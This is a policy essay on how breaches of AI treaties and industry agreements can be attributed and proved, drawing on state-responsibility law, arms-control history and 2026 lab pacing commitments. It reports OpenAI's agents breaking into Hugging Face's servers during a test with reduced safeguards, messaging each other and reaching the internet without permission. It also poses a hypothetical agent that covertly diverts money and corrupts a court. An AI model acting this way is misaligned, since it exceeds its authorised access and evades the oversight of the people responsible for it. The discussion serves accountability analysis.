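A state that isn't responsible for a private act may still be responsible for failing to prevent it. Lawyers call the duty to take reasonable preventive steps due diligence. In 1923, after gunmen killed members of an international border commission on Greek soil, a panel of jurists advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. The International Law Commission gives the example of a mob storming an embassy. The host state isn't responsible for the mob's actions, but it is responsible if it doesn't take the steps needed to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

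The breach here is the state's own omission, so an accuser has to show that the state was obliged to prevent the conduct, but not that the government secretly ordered it. That obligation must come from a treaty or some other rule, because the Articles determine whose conduct counts as a state's but not what states owe one another. If a treaty merely forbids its parties to train certain models, a government might be able to argue that it never promised to stop anyone else. The accuser also needs to know what the government could have seen and done, and most of the evidence for that is in the government's own files.

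### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

States can replace the default rule by agreement, as they did for space. Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. "The appropriate State Party" must also authorise and continually supervise private activities. In its summary of the treaty, UNOOSA, the UN's office for space affairs, lists a separate rule that makes states liable for damage caused by their space objects.

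In *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), law professor Jack Wright Nelson traces the clause to the Soviet draft. The Soviet Union first wanted to ban private companies from space. It settled for a rule making governments answer for them, which the Americans accepted after changing one phrase.

Nelson also shows how even a clause this direct can be disputed. On the traditional reading, "national activities" means everything a state's nationals do in space. Other lawyers read it as the activities of the nation itself, so that a state answers only for conduct already imputable to it under the general rules. The state would then only have to authorise and supervise private companies. Nelson thinks the two readings lead to similar results in practice, since a state can't lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids it to do and is supposed to notice what its companies are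 doing. This is persuasive when a state has licensed a forbidden activity. But when a company hides one, the state's responsibility under the second reading again depends on whether its supervision was adequate, which the government can dispute. An AI treaty could avoid this by referring to "activities of a party's nationals and companies" instead of "national activities".

According to M.J. Durkee, whom Nelson quotes, a company whose conduct counts as its state's can also help make law, because a government that stays silent while the company asserts a legal rule implicitly accepts the rule. For example, if a developer announced that computing power used after pretraining didn't count towards a treaty's limit and its government said nothing, other parties might later have to treat that interpretation as the government's own.

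### Three states and a rented data centre

A company from state A rents chips from a cloud firm based in state B. The chips are in a data centre in state C, and the company uses them to train a model that a treaty forbids. All three states are parties to the treaty, and investigators have proved which company did the training.

| | Default rules | Article VI wording, traditional reading | Article VI wording, narrow reading |
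|---|---|---|---|
| **A, the trainer's home** | Answers if it ordered, controlled or adopted the run | Answers for the run | Answers if it failed to authorise and supervise |
| **B, the cloud firm's home** | Answers if it used the firm to bring about the run | Unclear, because its firm supplied chips and didn't train anything | Answers if it was the "appropriate" supervisor |
| **C, the host** | Answers if its officials took part | Doesn't answer for foreign companies | Answers if it was the "appropriate" supervisor |

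If the company acted alone, the default rules hold no party to the agreement responsible for the forbidden model. Adding a duty of due diligence helps, but each state can still say that another was better placed to notice. State A can question the company's staff and examine its accounts. State B can require its cloud firm to know its customers, and the firm knows how many chips they rented and for how long. State C can send an inspector to the building. Each state may have too little evidence on its own to recognise the run as forbidden.

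On its traditional reading, the Article VI wording makes A answerable, which is a clear improvement. But the company could register in a fourth state that never signed, and A would then no longer be answerable unless the clause also covered companies that A's nationals control. A drafter could close most of these gaps by making a state answer for training on its territory as well as training by its companies, because a company can change its registration more easily than it can move a data centre. C may object that it is a small country that only earns rent from a building and has no AI inspectors. The treaty could address this by letting C recover its penalty from A or B if they concealed the training run from it.

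If the treaty refers to "the appropriate State Party" without naming it, states A, B and C can spend months discussing which of them it means. It would be quicker to make all three answer to the other parties and let them divide the cost among themselves later. This would also give each state a reason to watch the other two.

### Judging the cloud firm by whether it reported

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper mainly about technical and human checks on large-scale computing. It also briefly considers how to decide whether a cloud provider or its customer was complicit in a violation, and whether a government was behind a company's violation. It suggests looking at whether the provider or host government reported the violation, since either should usually notice one on its own chips or territory sooner than an international inspector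 would. Suspicion falls on the party it reports, or on the provider or government itself if it had a duty to report and stayed silent.

A cloud firm's silence is stronger evidence of complicity when an honest firm would probably have noticed and reported the run. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators start with a 20 percent suspicion that the firm was complicit. An honest firm would have noticed and reported the run 80 percent of the time, and a complicit one would have reported it only 5 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, silence raises the suspicion to about 54 percent, while a report lowers it to below 2 percent. But cloud firms often promise customers that they won't look at their data, which makes a run harder to notice. If an honest firm would have noticed and reported the run only 30 percent of the time, silence raises the suspicion to just 25 percent, which is a weak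 basis for an accusation.

A complicit firm could also collect the rent, wait until the model was finished, and then report its customer to gain a reputation for honesty. The report therefore has to come while the training run can still be stopped. A government that wanted a forbidden model and was willing to sacrifice the company training it could likewise wait until the model was finished before reporting the company.

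It would be simpler to treat silence as a breach in itself. The accuser would then have to prove that the firm had the information and didn't pass it on, but not why. In the rental case, B and C would be answerable for a specific failure, which they could avoid by reporting what they know. It would still be hard to show what an honest firm would have noticed, but an agreement can make this easier by listing the signs that require a report, such as one customer renting more than a set number of chips for more than a month.

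### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a rare case in which the public can follow every step from an unexplained attack to a named company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face's staff had reconstructed events from more than 17,000 recorded actions and reported the matter to law enforcement, but they still didn't know which model was responsible. It might have been a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or one that anybody could download.

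A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the company's own systems, and they linked it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some safeguards reduced. The announcement came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and ten days after the models first got into its servers.

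Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding details beyond an admission, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. A later Fortune (2026) article described a 23-page account that Hugging Face published at the end of July with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

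Hugging Face's records established what the intruder had done, but OpenAI, which ran the agents, was the first to say publicly that they were its own. The outside researchers began their assessment after that, so their work could test and explain OpenAI's account but wasn't the original source of the attribution. An admission is good evidence, because companies seldom confess to attacks they didn't commit, but an agreement that copied this process would depend on a voluntary admission unless some rule required one.

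### Agents that nobody instructed

OpenAI said the intrusion included dangerous actions "that no human directed". In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) also called the models' actions unintended, a by-product of trying to solve the test. If a company had promised its rivals not to attack anyone's systems, would such an intrusion break the promise?

The Articles on State Responsibility apply to states and were written before AI agents existed, so they offer only analogies. One is the official who exceeds his orders, as in the Caire case. On this view, OpenAI answers for the agents whatever it intended, because they were working on a task it had set, with computing power it had supplied. The other analogy is the hired outsider. Under the commentary to Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to people who aren't its officials generally doesn't take on the risk that they will carry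 out the instructions unlawfully. Responsibility then depends on whether the conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. OpenAI could say that it had assigned an exercise in an isolated environment and that attacking another company was well outside it. Hugging Face could reply that the agents were looking for the answers to that exercise.

The state official is a better model for AI agents than the private person. By default, states don't answer for what private people do, because those people have lives and purposes of their own. A company, by contrast, chooses how to train its agents, what they can access and how closely to watch them. If it could disown any act it hadn't ordered, it would also have less reason to watch them.

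An agreement still has to specify which company is responsible for an agent. A rule based on who owns the hardware would have blamed Hugging Face for part of the attack against it, because the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's own servers. A rule that blamed whoever built the model would make a developer answer for strangers who downloaded it years earlier. The fairest rule holds the party that started an agent responsible for it and for any other agents that agent creates or recruits. That party's records are usually the best evidence, so the rule works only if the party must keep them.

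Agents can also prevent an agreement from being signed. States and companies act only through agents, human or artificial, and nobody will sign a deal with a party that can't show that its agents will carry it out. For example, developers X and Y might negotiate a deal to adopt common safety measures and share the profits of advanced AI, so that neither has to race. But Y has told its AI agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. The agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it straight to Y's shareholders. Because the money would never pass through Y, X would have little chance of recovering its share even if it found out. X might also fear that Y's agent would corrupt the court that heard its complaint. X therefore declines the deal, even though Y's managers may be sincere.

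A proposal called law-following AI is meant to restore X's confidence. Both companies would promise that all their sufficiently advanced agents obey the law, and would instruct those agents to treat the agreement as binding on them. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, could check the agents and how their developers had trained them. Any ambiguity in the agreement would be resolved in favour of tighter limits on the agents. In a dispute, neither company could use AI for legal advantage unless the other had equal access to the same technology.

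The proposal works only if an inspector can tell that an agent will still obey the law after deployment, which current tests can't guarantee. It must also settle whose law applies when an agent works across several countries. Imputation is more modest. It would stop Y from disowning its second agent, but it wouldn't stop that agent from sending the money away. X would still need some of Y's assets within reach, such as a deposit, to be sure of getting paid.

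### Three ways to write the clause

A *fault* clause makes a party answer only for what it ordered, directed or knowingly helped. Under a *due diligence* clause, it also answers for violations it could have prevented with reasonable care. A *strict responsibility* clause makes it answer for every forbidden act by its companies or AI agents, or on its territory, however careful it was.

Suppose investigators have traced 100 forbidden training runs to particular companies. Governments secretly ordered 20 of these runs and could have stopped another 30 with reasonable checks. They could not have prevented the other 50. Accusers can prove a secret order in one case out of four and lax supervision in one case out of two. These figures are invented, but secret orders are probably harder to prove than lax supervision.

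| Clause | How a government can deny a breach | Breaches proved | Proved, though the government couldn't have prevented the run | Penalty needed to cancel a gain of 1 point from ordering a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | "The company acted alone" | 5 | 0 | 4 points |
| Due diligence | "Our checks were reasonable" | 25 | 0 | 2 points |
| Strict responsibility | Only by disputing the run or its link to the company or territory | 100 | 50 | 1 point |

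Under the fault clause, no careful government is blamed here, but three out of four guilty ones escape. Under strict responsibility, all the guilty ones are caught, but governments are also blamed for 50 runs they couldn't have stopped. The due diligence clause looks like a good compromise, but its figure of zero wrongly blamed governments assumes that judges never mistake bad luck for carelessness, and in hindsight almost any missed warning looks like neglect. OpenAI has acknowledged that in late May one of its teams saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission, and that the leaders handling a security incident on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. A critic would call that a failure of care, and the company could answer that nobody had seen agents behave this way on such a scale before. Under a strict clause, neither argument would affect whether there had been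 a breach, because the link between the agents and OpenAI would be enough.

Agreements between companies face the same choice over subsidiaries and contractors. International law generally treats each company as separate, except where the separation is used for fraud or evasion. Under a fault clause, the developer in the opening example, which trained a model abroad through a subsidiary during a pause, could say that the subsidiary had made its own decision. Its rivals would need internal emails to prove otherwise. Under a strict clause, they would need only the company register to show ownership and proof that the training run took place.

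Under strict responsibility, a government that reports one of its own companies also reports its own breach, so it may say nothing. The other parties then lose the witness that Baker and colleagues would rely on. States may also refuse to sign a clause that blames them for events outside their control, or accept it only if the penalties are too small to deter anyone. Due diligence gives a government more reason to report, because a prompt report is evidence that it took care.

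A treaty can keep much of both advantages by deciding responsibility for a breach separately from the penalty. The party would always be responsible for the run, and would have to stop it and make up for the damage. It would face the full penalty unless it had reported the violation before anyone else exposed it and could show that it had taken agreed precautions. A government that had secretly ordered a run could still try to reduce its penalty by reporting it, so the treaty would have to offer the reduction only until the company finished training the model.

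## Proposals that make refusal visible

A government or company can turn down an offer to make an agreement before there is any agreement to break. Several leading AI developers say they want the whole industry to slow down. A public offer on fair terms tests that claim, because a developer that refuses has to explain why.

In the payoff table for labs A and B, each gets 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. A lab with those payoffs should accept a deal in which reliable checks hold both labs to the slower pace, even if it would have cheated without the checks. A lab that refuses may prefer racing to a joint slowdown because it expects to win, but it may also distrust the checks or think the terms unfair. A well-designed offer removes the last two reasons, so refusing it is good evidence that the lab is unwilling to slow down.

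### Offering to match

The simplest offer sets out what the proposer will give up and what it wants in return, and takes effect only if the others accept. At the Washington naval conference in November 1921, the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 large American warships, some of them still under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in exchange. Britain and Japan could hardly reply with only general support for disarmament, since everyone now knew which ships they would be refusing to give up. They signed a treaty with the United States, France and Italy less than three months later.

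Matching offers have two weaknesses. The proposer gives up nothing if the others refuse, and it also chooses what counts as a match. Hughes's plan left Japan with about three-fifths of the American tonnage, which many Japanese naval officers resented, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### Going first

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a different approach in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. One side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything, and invites a response. The concession must be one the other side can verify, and it must not weaken the proposer's ability to retaliate against an attack. If the other side responds, the next concession can be larger. If it doesn't, the proposer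 keeps making small concessions for a while before giving up.

A lab that slows down in small steps loses less if the other lab doesn't follow. In the harsher version of the payoff table, a lab that slows down alone gets −5 points instead of the 1 it would get if both raced. If it divides the slowdown into ten equal steps, and the loss is proportional, it loses only 0.6 points when the other lab doesn't match the first step.

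President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the episode as a trial of Osgood's idea in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). The episode is weak evidence, though, because both superpowers had carried out large series of tests in 1962 and could stop for a while with little disadvantage.

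An opponent can also accept a concession and give nothing back. Osgood let the opponent choose how to respond so that reciprocating would be easier, but this allows an unwilling opponent to make a token gesture and claim to have reciprocated.

### Pledges that start once enough parties join

Under a threshold pledge, each party promises to act once enough others have made the same promise. Nobody has to slow down alone, so a lab that refuses to pledge can't give that fear as its reason.

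Suppose five labs consider such a pledge and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being willing to sign. If all five must sign, the pledge takes effect only 33 percent of the time. If four are enough, this rises to 74 percent. The lower threshold also makes a signature better evidence of sincerity. When all five are needed, a lab that signs has a 41 percent chance of having to keep its promise, so an insincere lab can sign and hope that another refuses. When four are enough, the chance is 82 percent. But a lab that refuses may then race while the other four slow down.

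The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until all 44 states on a list have ratified it. In 2025, nine of them had either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. Anyone can look up which nine, but each can cite the others' refusal to justify its own. When Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, its government said it was merely copying the position of the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it.

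The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a lower threshold. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the treaty could still take effect, but only if Russia joined. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold based on size can still give one large party a veto, which lets that party demand something in return for ratifying.

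### Open texts with a public list

A body can also publish a text that anyone may sign and a list of its signatories. Outsiders can then see who has not signed without following any negotiations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, works this way. The list of signatories that the European Commission released that August included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

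Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected those on transparency and copyright. Its partial signature was more informative than Meta's outright refusal because it showed which subjects the company objected to. If the code had been a single document, xAI's objections to the copyright rules might have looked like opposition to safety rules.

A company's absence from a list of signatories is often ambiguous. The company may do too little business in Europe to bother signing, or may object to one paragraph. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the AI Act, and may show in other ways that it does. Signing is ambiguous too, because a company can sign to improve its reputation and then do as little as the text allows.

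### The joker

John Spanier and Joseph Nogee described a more serious problem in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), their study of Soviet and American negotiations after the Second World War. They argued that each side made attractive proposals to win over public opinion, but included at least one clause, the "joker", that the other was bound to reject. When the other side rejected the proposal, the proposer accused it of opposing disarmament.

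In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority. It would give up its bombs only once controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviets proposed instead to ban and destroy all atomic weapons first and set up controls later, which would have disarmed only the United States. Each government could call the other the obstacle to peace, and neither refusal showed much about who wanted an agreement.

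To see how much a joker matters, suppose observers initially think there is a 30 percent chance that a party would reject any deal.

| Terms | Chance that a willing party refuses | Chance that an unwilling party refuses | Suspicion after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 10% | 95% | 80% |
| The same, with a joker added | 90% | 95% | 31% |

The party gives the same answer in both rows, but only the refusal of fair terms is evidence against it.

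A clause that the other side hates may still be necessary, so it can be hard to tell whether it is a joker. For instance, no American government would have given up its bombs without inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed. Four tests can help an outsider judge an offer.

- **Equal burdens.** If an offer would cost the other side much more than the proposer, even a willing party may refuse.
- **Cost to the proposer.** A party that expects a refusal can offer anything. It is more believable if it has already given something up.
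- **Readiness to be inspected first.** This makes it harder for the other side to blame its refusal on distrust, and a proposer that planned to cheat would be reluctant to agree.
- **Terms open to amendment.** The other side can name the clause it can't accept. If the proposer removes the clause and the other side still refuses, the clause probably wasn't the real reason.

An offer that fails these tests can still backfire on an insincere proposer if the other side accepts. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted many of the West's proposals, including its ceilings on troop numbers, though it added a condition about foreign military bases that the West could not be expected to accept. In September the United States placed a reservation on all its earlier proposals.

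### Gorbachev's test moratorium

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that his country would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. The Reagan administration refused and instead invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. The Soviet Union declined the invitation because going would have meant accepting that testing would continue.

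At first Gorbachev's offer did poorly on most of the criteria. Both countries would have stopped nuclear testing, but American officials said the Soviet Union had just finished an intensive series of tests and could pause more easily. The United States also wanted tests for its planned missile defences. A five-month halt did little harm to the Soviet military, and Gorbachev hadn't offered inspections on Soviet soil.

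The Soviet Union improved its offer over time. Gorbachev extended the moratorium repeatedly while the United States carried out about 20 tests, so the Soviet side gave up more the longer it held off testing. In July 1986 it let American scientists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened Washington's frequent argument that it couldn't verify a test ban. Officials then relied more on another argument, that the United States would need to test for as long as it depended on nuclear weapons, which revealed their more important objection.

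The offer also influenced American politics. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, although it dropped the measure before that October's summit. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of the year. The moratorium didn't produce a ban, but it showed which government wanted to keep testing. This was possible because seismometers abroad could detect most explosions, so other countries didn't have to take Gorbachev's word that his tests had stopped.

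### Anthropic's offers and OpenAI's reply

On 5 June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers but did not pause on its own, The Next Web reported. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark. Anthropic's promise to slow down was in effect a threshold pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches described it as a promise "that never has to be kept", because one rival never would slow down.

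In July employees of several developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. An early copy had 1,171 signatures and a later one had 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. But the letter committed no company to anything and the signatories gave up little by signing, so it couldn't expose an unwilling company. It may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In an assurance game, where each lab races mainly out of fear that the others will, that knowledge makes restraint less risky.

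In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. This offer did better on the four tests. Every developer would bear roughly the same burden, and Anthropic would be inspected first without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic also accepted some changes to the terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, called for evaluators to have full editorial control and no pay that depended on their findings. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators published, then became more flexible. By 15 October, six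 METR employees had access to its systems, and Anthropic said it couldn't veto their findings on risks, though it could require narrow redactions.

On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. On 16 November, 65 days later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and it expected to deepen the relationships.

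OpenAI therefore did part of what Altman had promised. It could say it had kept its word because neither company had defined "employee-like access" before Altman agreed to it. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord, which calls only for independent assessment. When the terms are this vague, a company that doesn't want to match an offer can accept it and deliver less. If Amodei had listed what evaluators could read and whom they could interview, outsiders could have compared OpenAI's programme with the list.

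### The six-week delay

Unlike the June promise, Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks didn't depend on rivals. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

Anthropic's delay was a poor first step by Osgood's rules. He wanted concessions to be announced in advance and easy to verify, but Anthropic announced this one at the end of November, the month training was supposed to start, and outsiders can't confirm the dates. Tech Trenches dates the prospectus that first disclosed a delay to 26 October. Amodei may therefore have been inviting others to follow a decision Anthropic had already made for its own reasons, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.

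It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei considers six weeks substantial in a close race, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors. But WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic had also just launched new models and was still selling them. A better example of a sacrifice may be Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June, which, by Amodei's account, probably lost the company much of its lead.

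Nobody outside can yet say whether Anthropic has kept its promise, because the delay isn't due to end until January.

OpenAI made its own offer on the same day. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) says the company called on developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Each developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. OpenAI also promised to publish figures on its models' progress that its competitors would find useful, which is a small sacrifice. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the company didn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. A rival can therefore agree to the proposal without giving anything up, and it has nothing definite to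 refuse.

### Google, Meta, Washington and Beijing

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's September essay within nine hours. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Hassabis said that the direction was correct and the details needed work. He had been more specific in July, when he proposed that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch (Semafor, *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*). If the body found major risks, the labs could coordinate a slowdown. The offer was definite, but it would have taken effect only after the government created the body.

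Berkowitz's account of that day doesn't include a reply from Meta. Several of Meta's senior researchers, including its chief scientist, had signed the July letter, but their signatures didn't commit the company. Meta and Google both signed the White House Accord, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But the accord's promise of an outside auditor is weaker than Anthropic's commitment, because a company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor for a short visit.

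Amodei had asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, but the White House settled for voluntary promises. President Trump had also objected to a coordinated slowdown, and his administration doesn't want to lose the US lead over China.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour them over competitors. This is a fair version of the cost test. But Sacks also warned that a slowdown would let China catch up, so his challenge contained a joker too: he could accuse the labs of weakening the country if they accepted, and call them insincere if they refused.

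Amodei's offer to Beijing may also contain a term that China cannot accept. He argues that American developers can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In his second essay, he says that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. From Beijing's point of view, China would be agreeing to stay behind while its rival went on blocking its chip supply. Amodei could reply that the controls are a separate policy, and that the American lead is what makes it safe to slow down at all. Even so, a Chinese government that wanted a deal might turn this one down, so a refusal would be weak evidence that China opposed a deal.

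China hasn't received a formal proposal to limit training, so it hasn't had one to refuse. Amodei runs a company and can't make one for the US government, which has proposed only talks. China accepted those. Berkowitz writes that in September nobody in China was having the same second thoughts about speed, but that describes the public mood, not a reply to a proposal. The US could test China's willingness by proposing the same limit for both countries, opening an American data centre to Chinese inspectors first, and asking which clauses China would change. If China still refused, it would be much harder to blame the terms.

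### Self-interest

Some critics think the developers' offers are mainly commercial. In October 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged its leaders sincere. He also quoted the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but thinks the company makes matters worse by building AI at all.

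A proposer's motives matter less than the terms it offers. A company that would profit from a joint slowdown has a good reason to keep to one, and Hughes offered to scrap warships partly because Congress didn't want to pay for them. Self-interest becomes a problem when the terms favour the proposer. For example, a leading lab that proposes freezing everyone at their current level would keep its lead, and a rich lab can afford safety tests that would bankrupt a small one. Critics can check an offer for such terms without guessing its author's motives.

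Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements in either direction. Before his essay appeared, Anthropic had paused some of its training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping. These pauses make it less likely that the talk of slowing down was only marketing, but each company set its own terms and could end its pause at any time.

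### Antitrust law as a reason or an excuse

A developer that doesn't want to join a slowdown can say that antitrust law forbids it. In the United States this is partly true. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat agreements to restrict output as among the most serious violations. If the leading labs jointly agreed not to train better models for six months, a prosecutor could argue that they had agreed to restrict output.

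Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the federal government wanted. It closed the case about five months later without taking action, but the investigation alone may have discouraged other companies from making similar deals.

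Even a public offer to match can be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell his only rival the terms on which he would end a price war, and the Commission could object whether or not the rival accepted. A chief executive who announced "we will train less if you do" could face a similar complaint, although a real safety purpose might make the case harder to prove.

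Antitrust law is a much weaker reason for refusing other things. It doesn't stop a company from deciding on its own to delay its model or admit evaluators. Competitors may generally lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement, a procedure known as a business review. A company that blames antitrust law for its refusal but has never requested a review, or asked Congress for an exemption, is probably using the law as an excuse.

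Amodei and Altman, the two leading proposers, differ on how much of an obstacle the law is. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman said that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety, ABC News reported. Both can be right, since Altman was talking about safety work in general and Amodei about limits that competitors agree on. But OpenAI's November proposal relies on such limits, and Diario TI notes that it gives governments no specific role. That makes it riskier under antitrust law than Amodei's plan to have Congress set the limits. If OpenAI's rivals cite the Sherman Act when they reject its proposal, OpenAI could ask them to join it in requesting a business review.

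## Writing commitments whose breach can be seen and assigned

If OpenAI's rivals accepted its November proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, someone would have to draft the text, and the wording would determine what an accuser later had to prove. If a company promised "we will publish our chip use on the first of every month", outsiders would notice within a day if it broke that promise. If it promised "we will not build dangerously capable models", which sounds stricter, they might never be able to prove a breach.

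The table shows seven choices that a drafter has to make, using an invented limit on large training runs by five companies.

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard or line | No party will train an excessively large model. | No party will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting all work on it before release. |
| Joint or individual duty | The parties will together keep their training below 10^27 FLOP a year. | Each party will keep its own training below 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. |
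| Outcome, conduct or equipment | No party will let its training endanger the public. | Each party will fit a sealed meter to every cluster of more than 10,000 chips. |
| Date and officer | The parties will fit the meters as soon as practicable. | Each party will fit the meters by 1 March 2027, and its chief technology officer will sign a statement that it has. |
| Evidence | Each party will keep its meter readings and share them where appropriate. | Each party will publish its readings by the fifth of every month. A missing reading is a breach. |
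| Exit | A party may leave if its interests require it. | A party may leave six months after publishing a notice, and its duties continue until then. |
| Change | The parties may update these rules as technology develops. | A change takes effect once every party has signed it. Until then the old text applies. |

### Putting it in writing

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November on human control of military AI settles none of these points, because neither government has published a text. According to VOA, the public learned of it when Bessent described it to CNBC.

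A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court ruled that his statement bound Norway. But Ihlen had made a note of what he said, and Norway didn't deny it, whereas no agreed record of the conversation in Shenzhen is public.

A promise that humans will always take part in military decisions would be weak even on paper, because an officer who approves 500 targets an hour without looking at them still takes part in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits specify which decisions humans must make. A stronger clause would require a named officer to examine the evidence for each strike and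 sign a record of the decision. The other government wouldn't normally see those records, but it could ask for one after a suspicious attack, and a refusal would count against the army that had promised to keep it.

### Lines and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A standard works for drivers because a court can decide afterwards who was careless. Rival governments and AI companies often have no court that all of them accept, so under a standard each party judges its own conduct. For example, Anthropic has delayed a training run and will decide whether to extend the delay based on whether it is satisfied with its own progress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It could therefore start the run in January or wait until June without breaking its promise.

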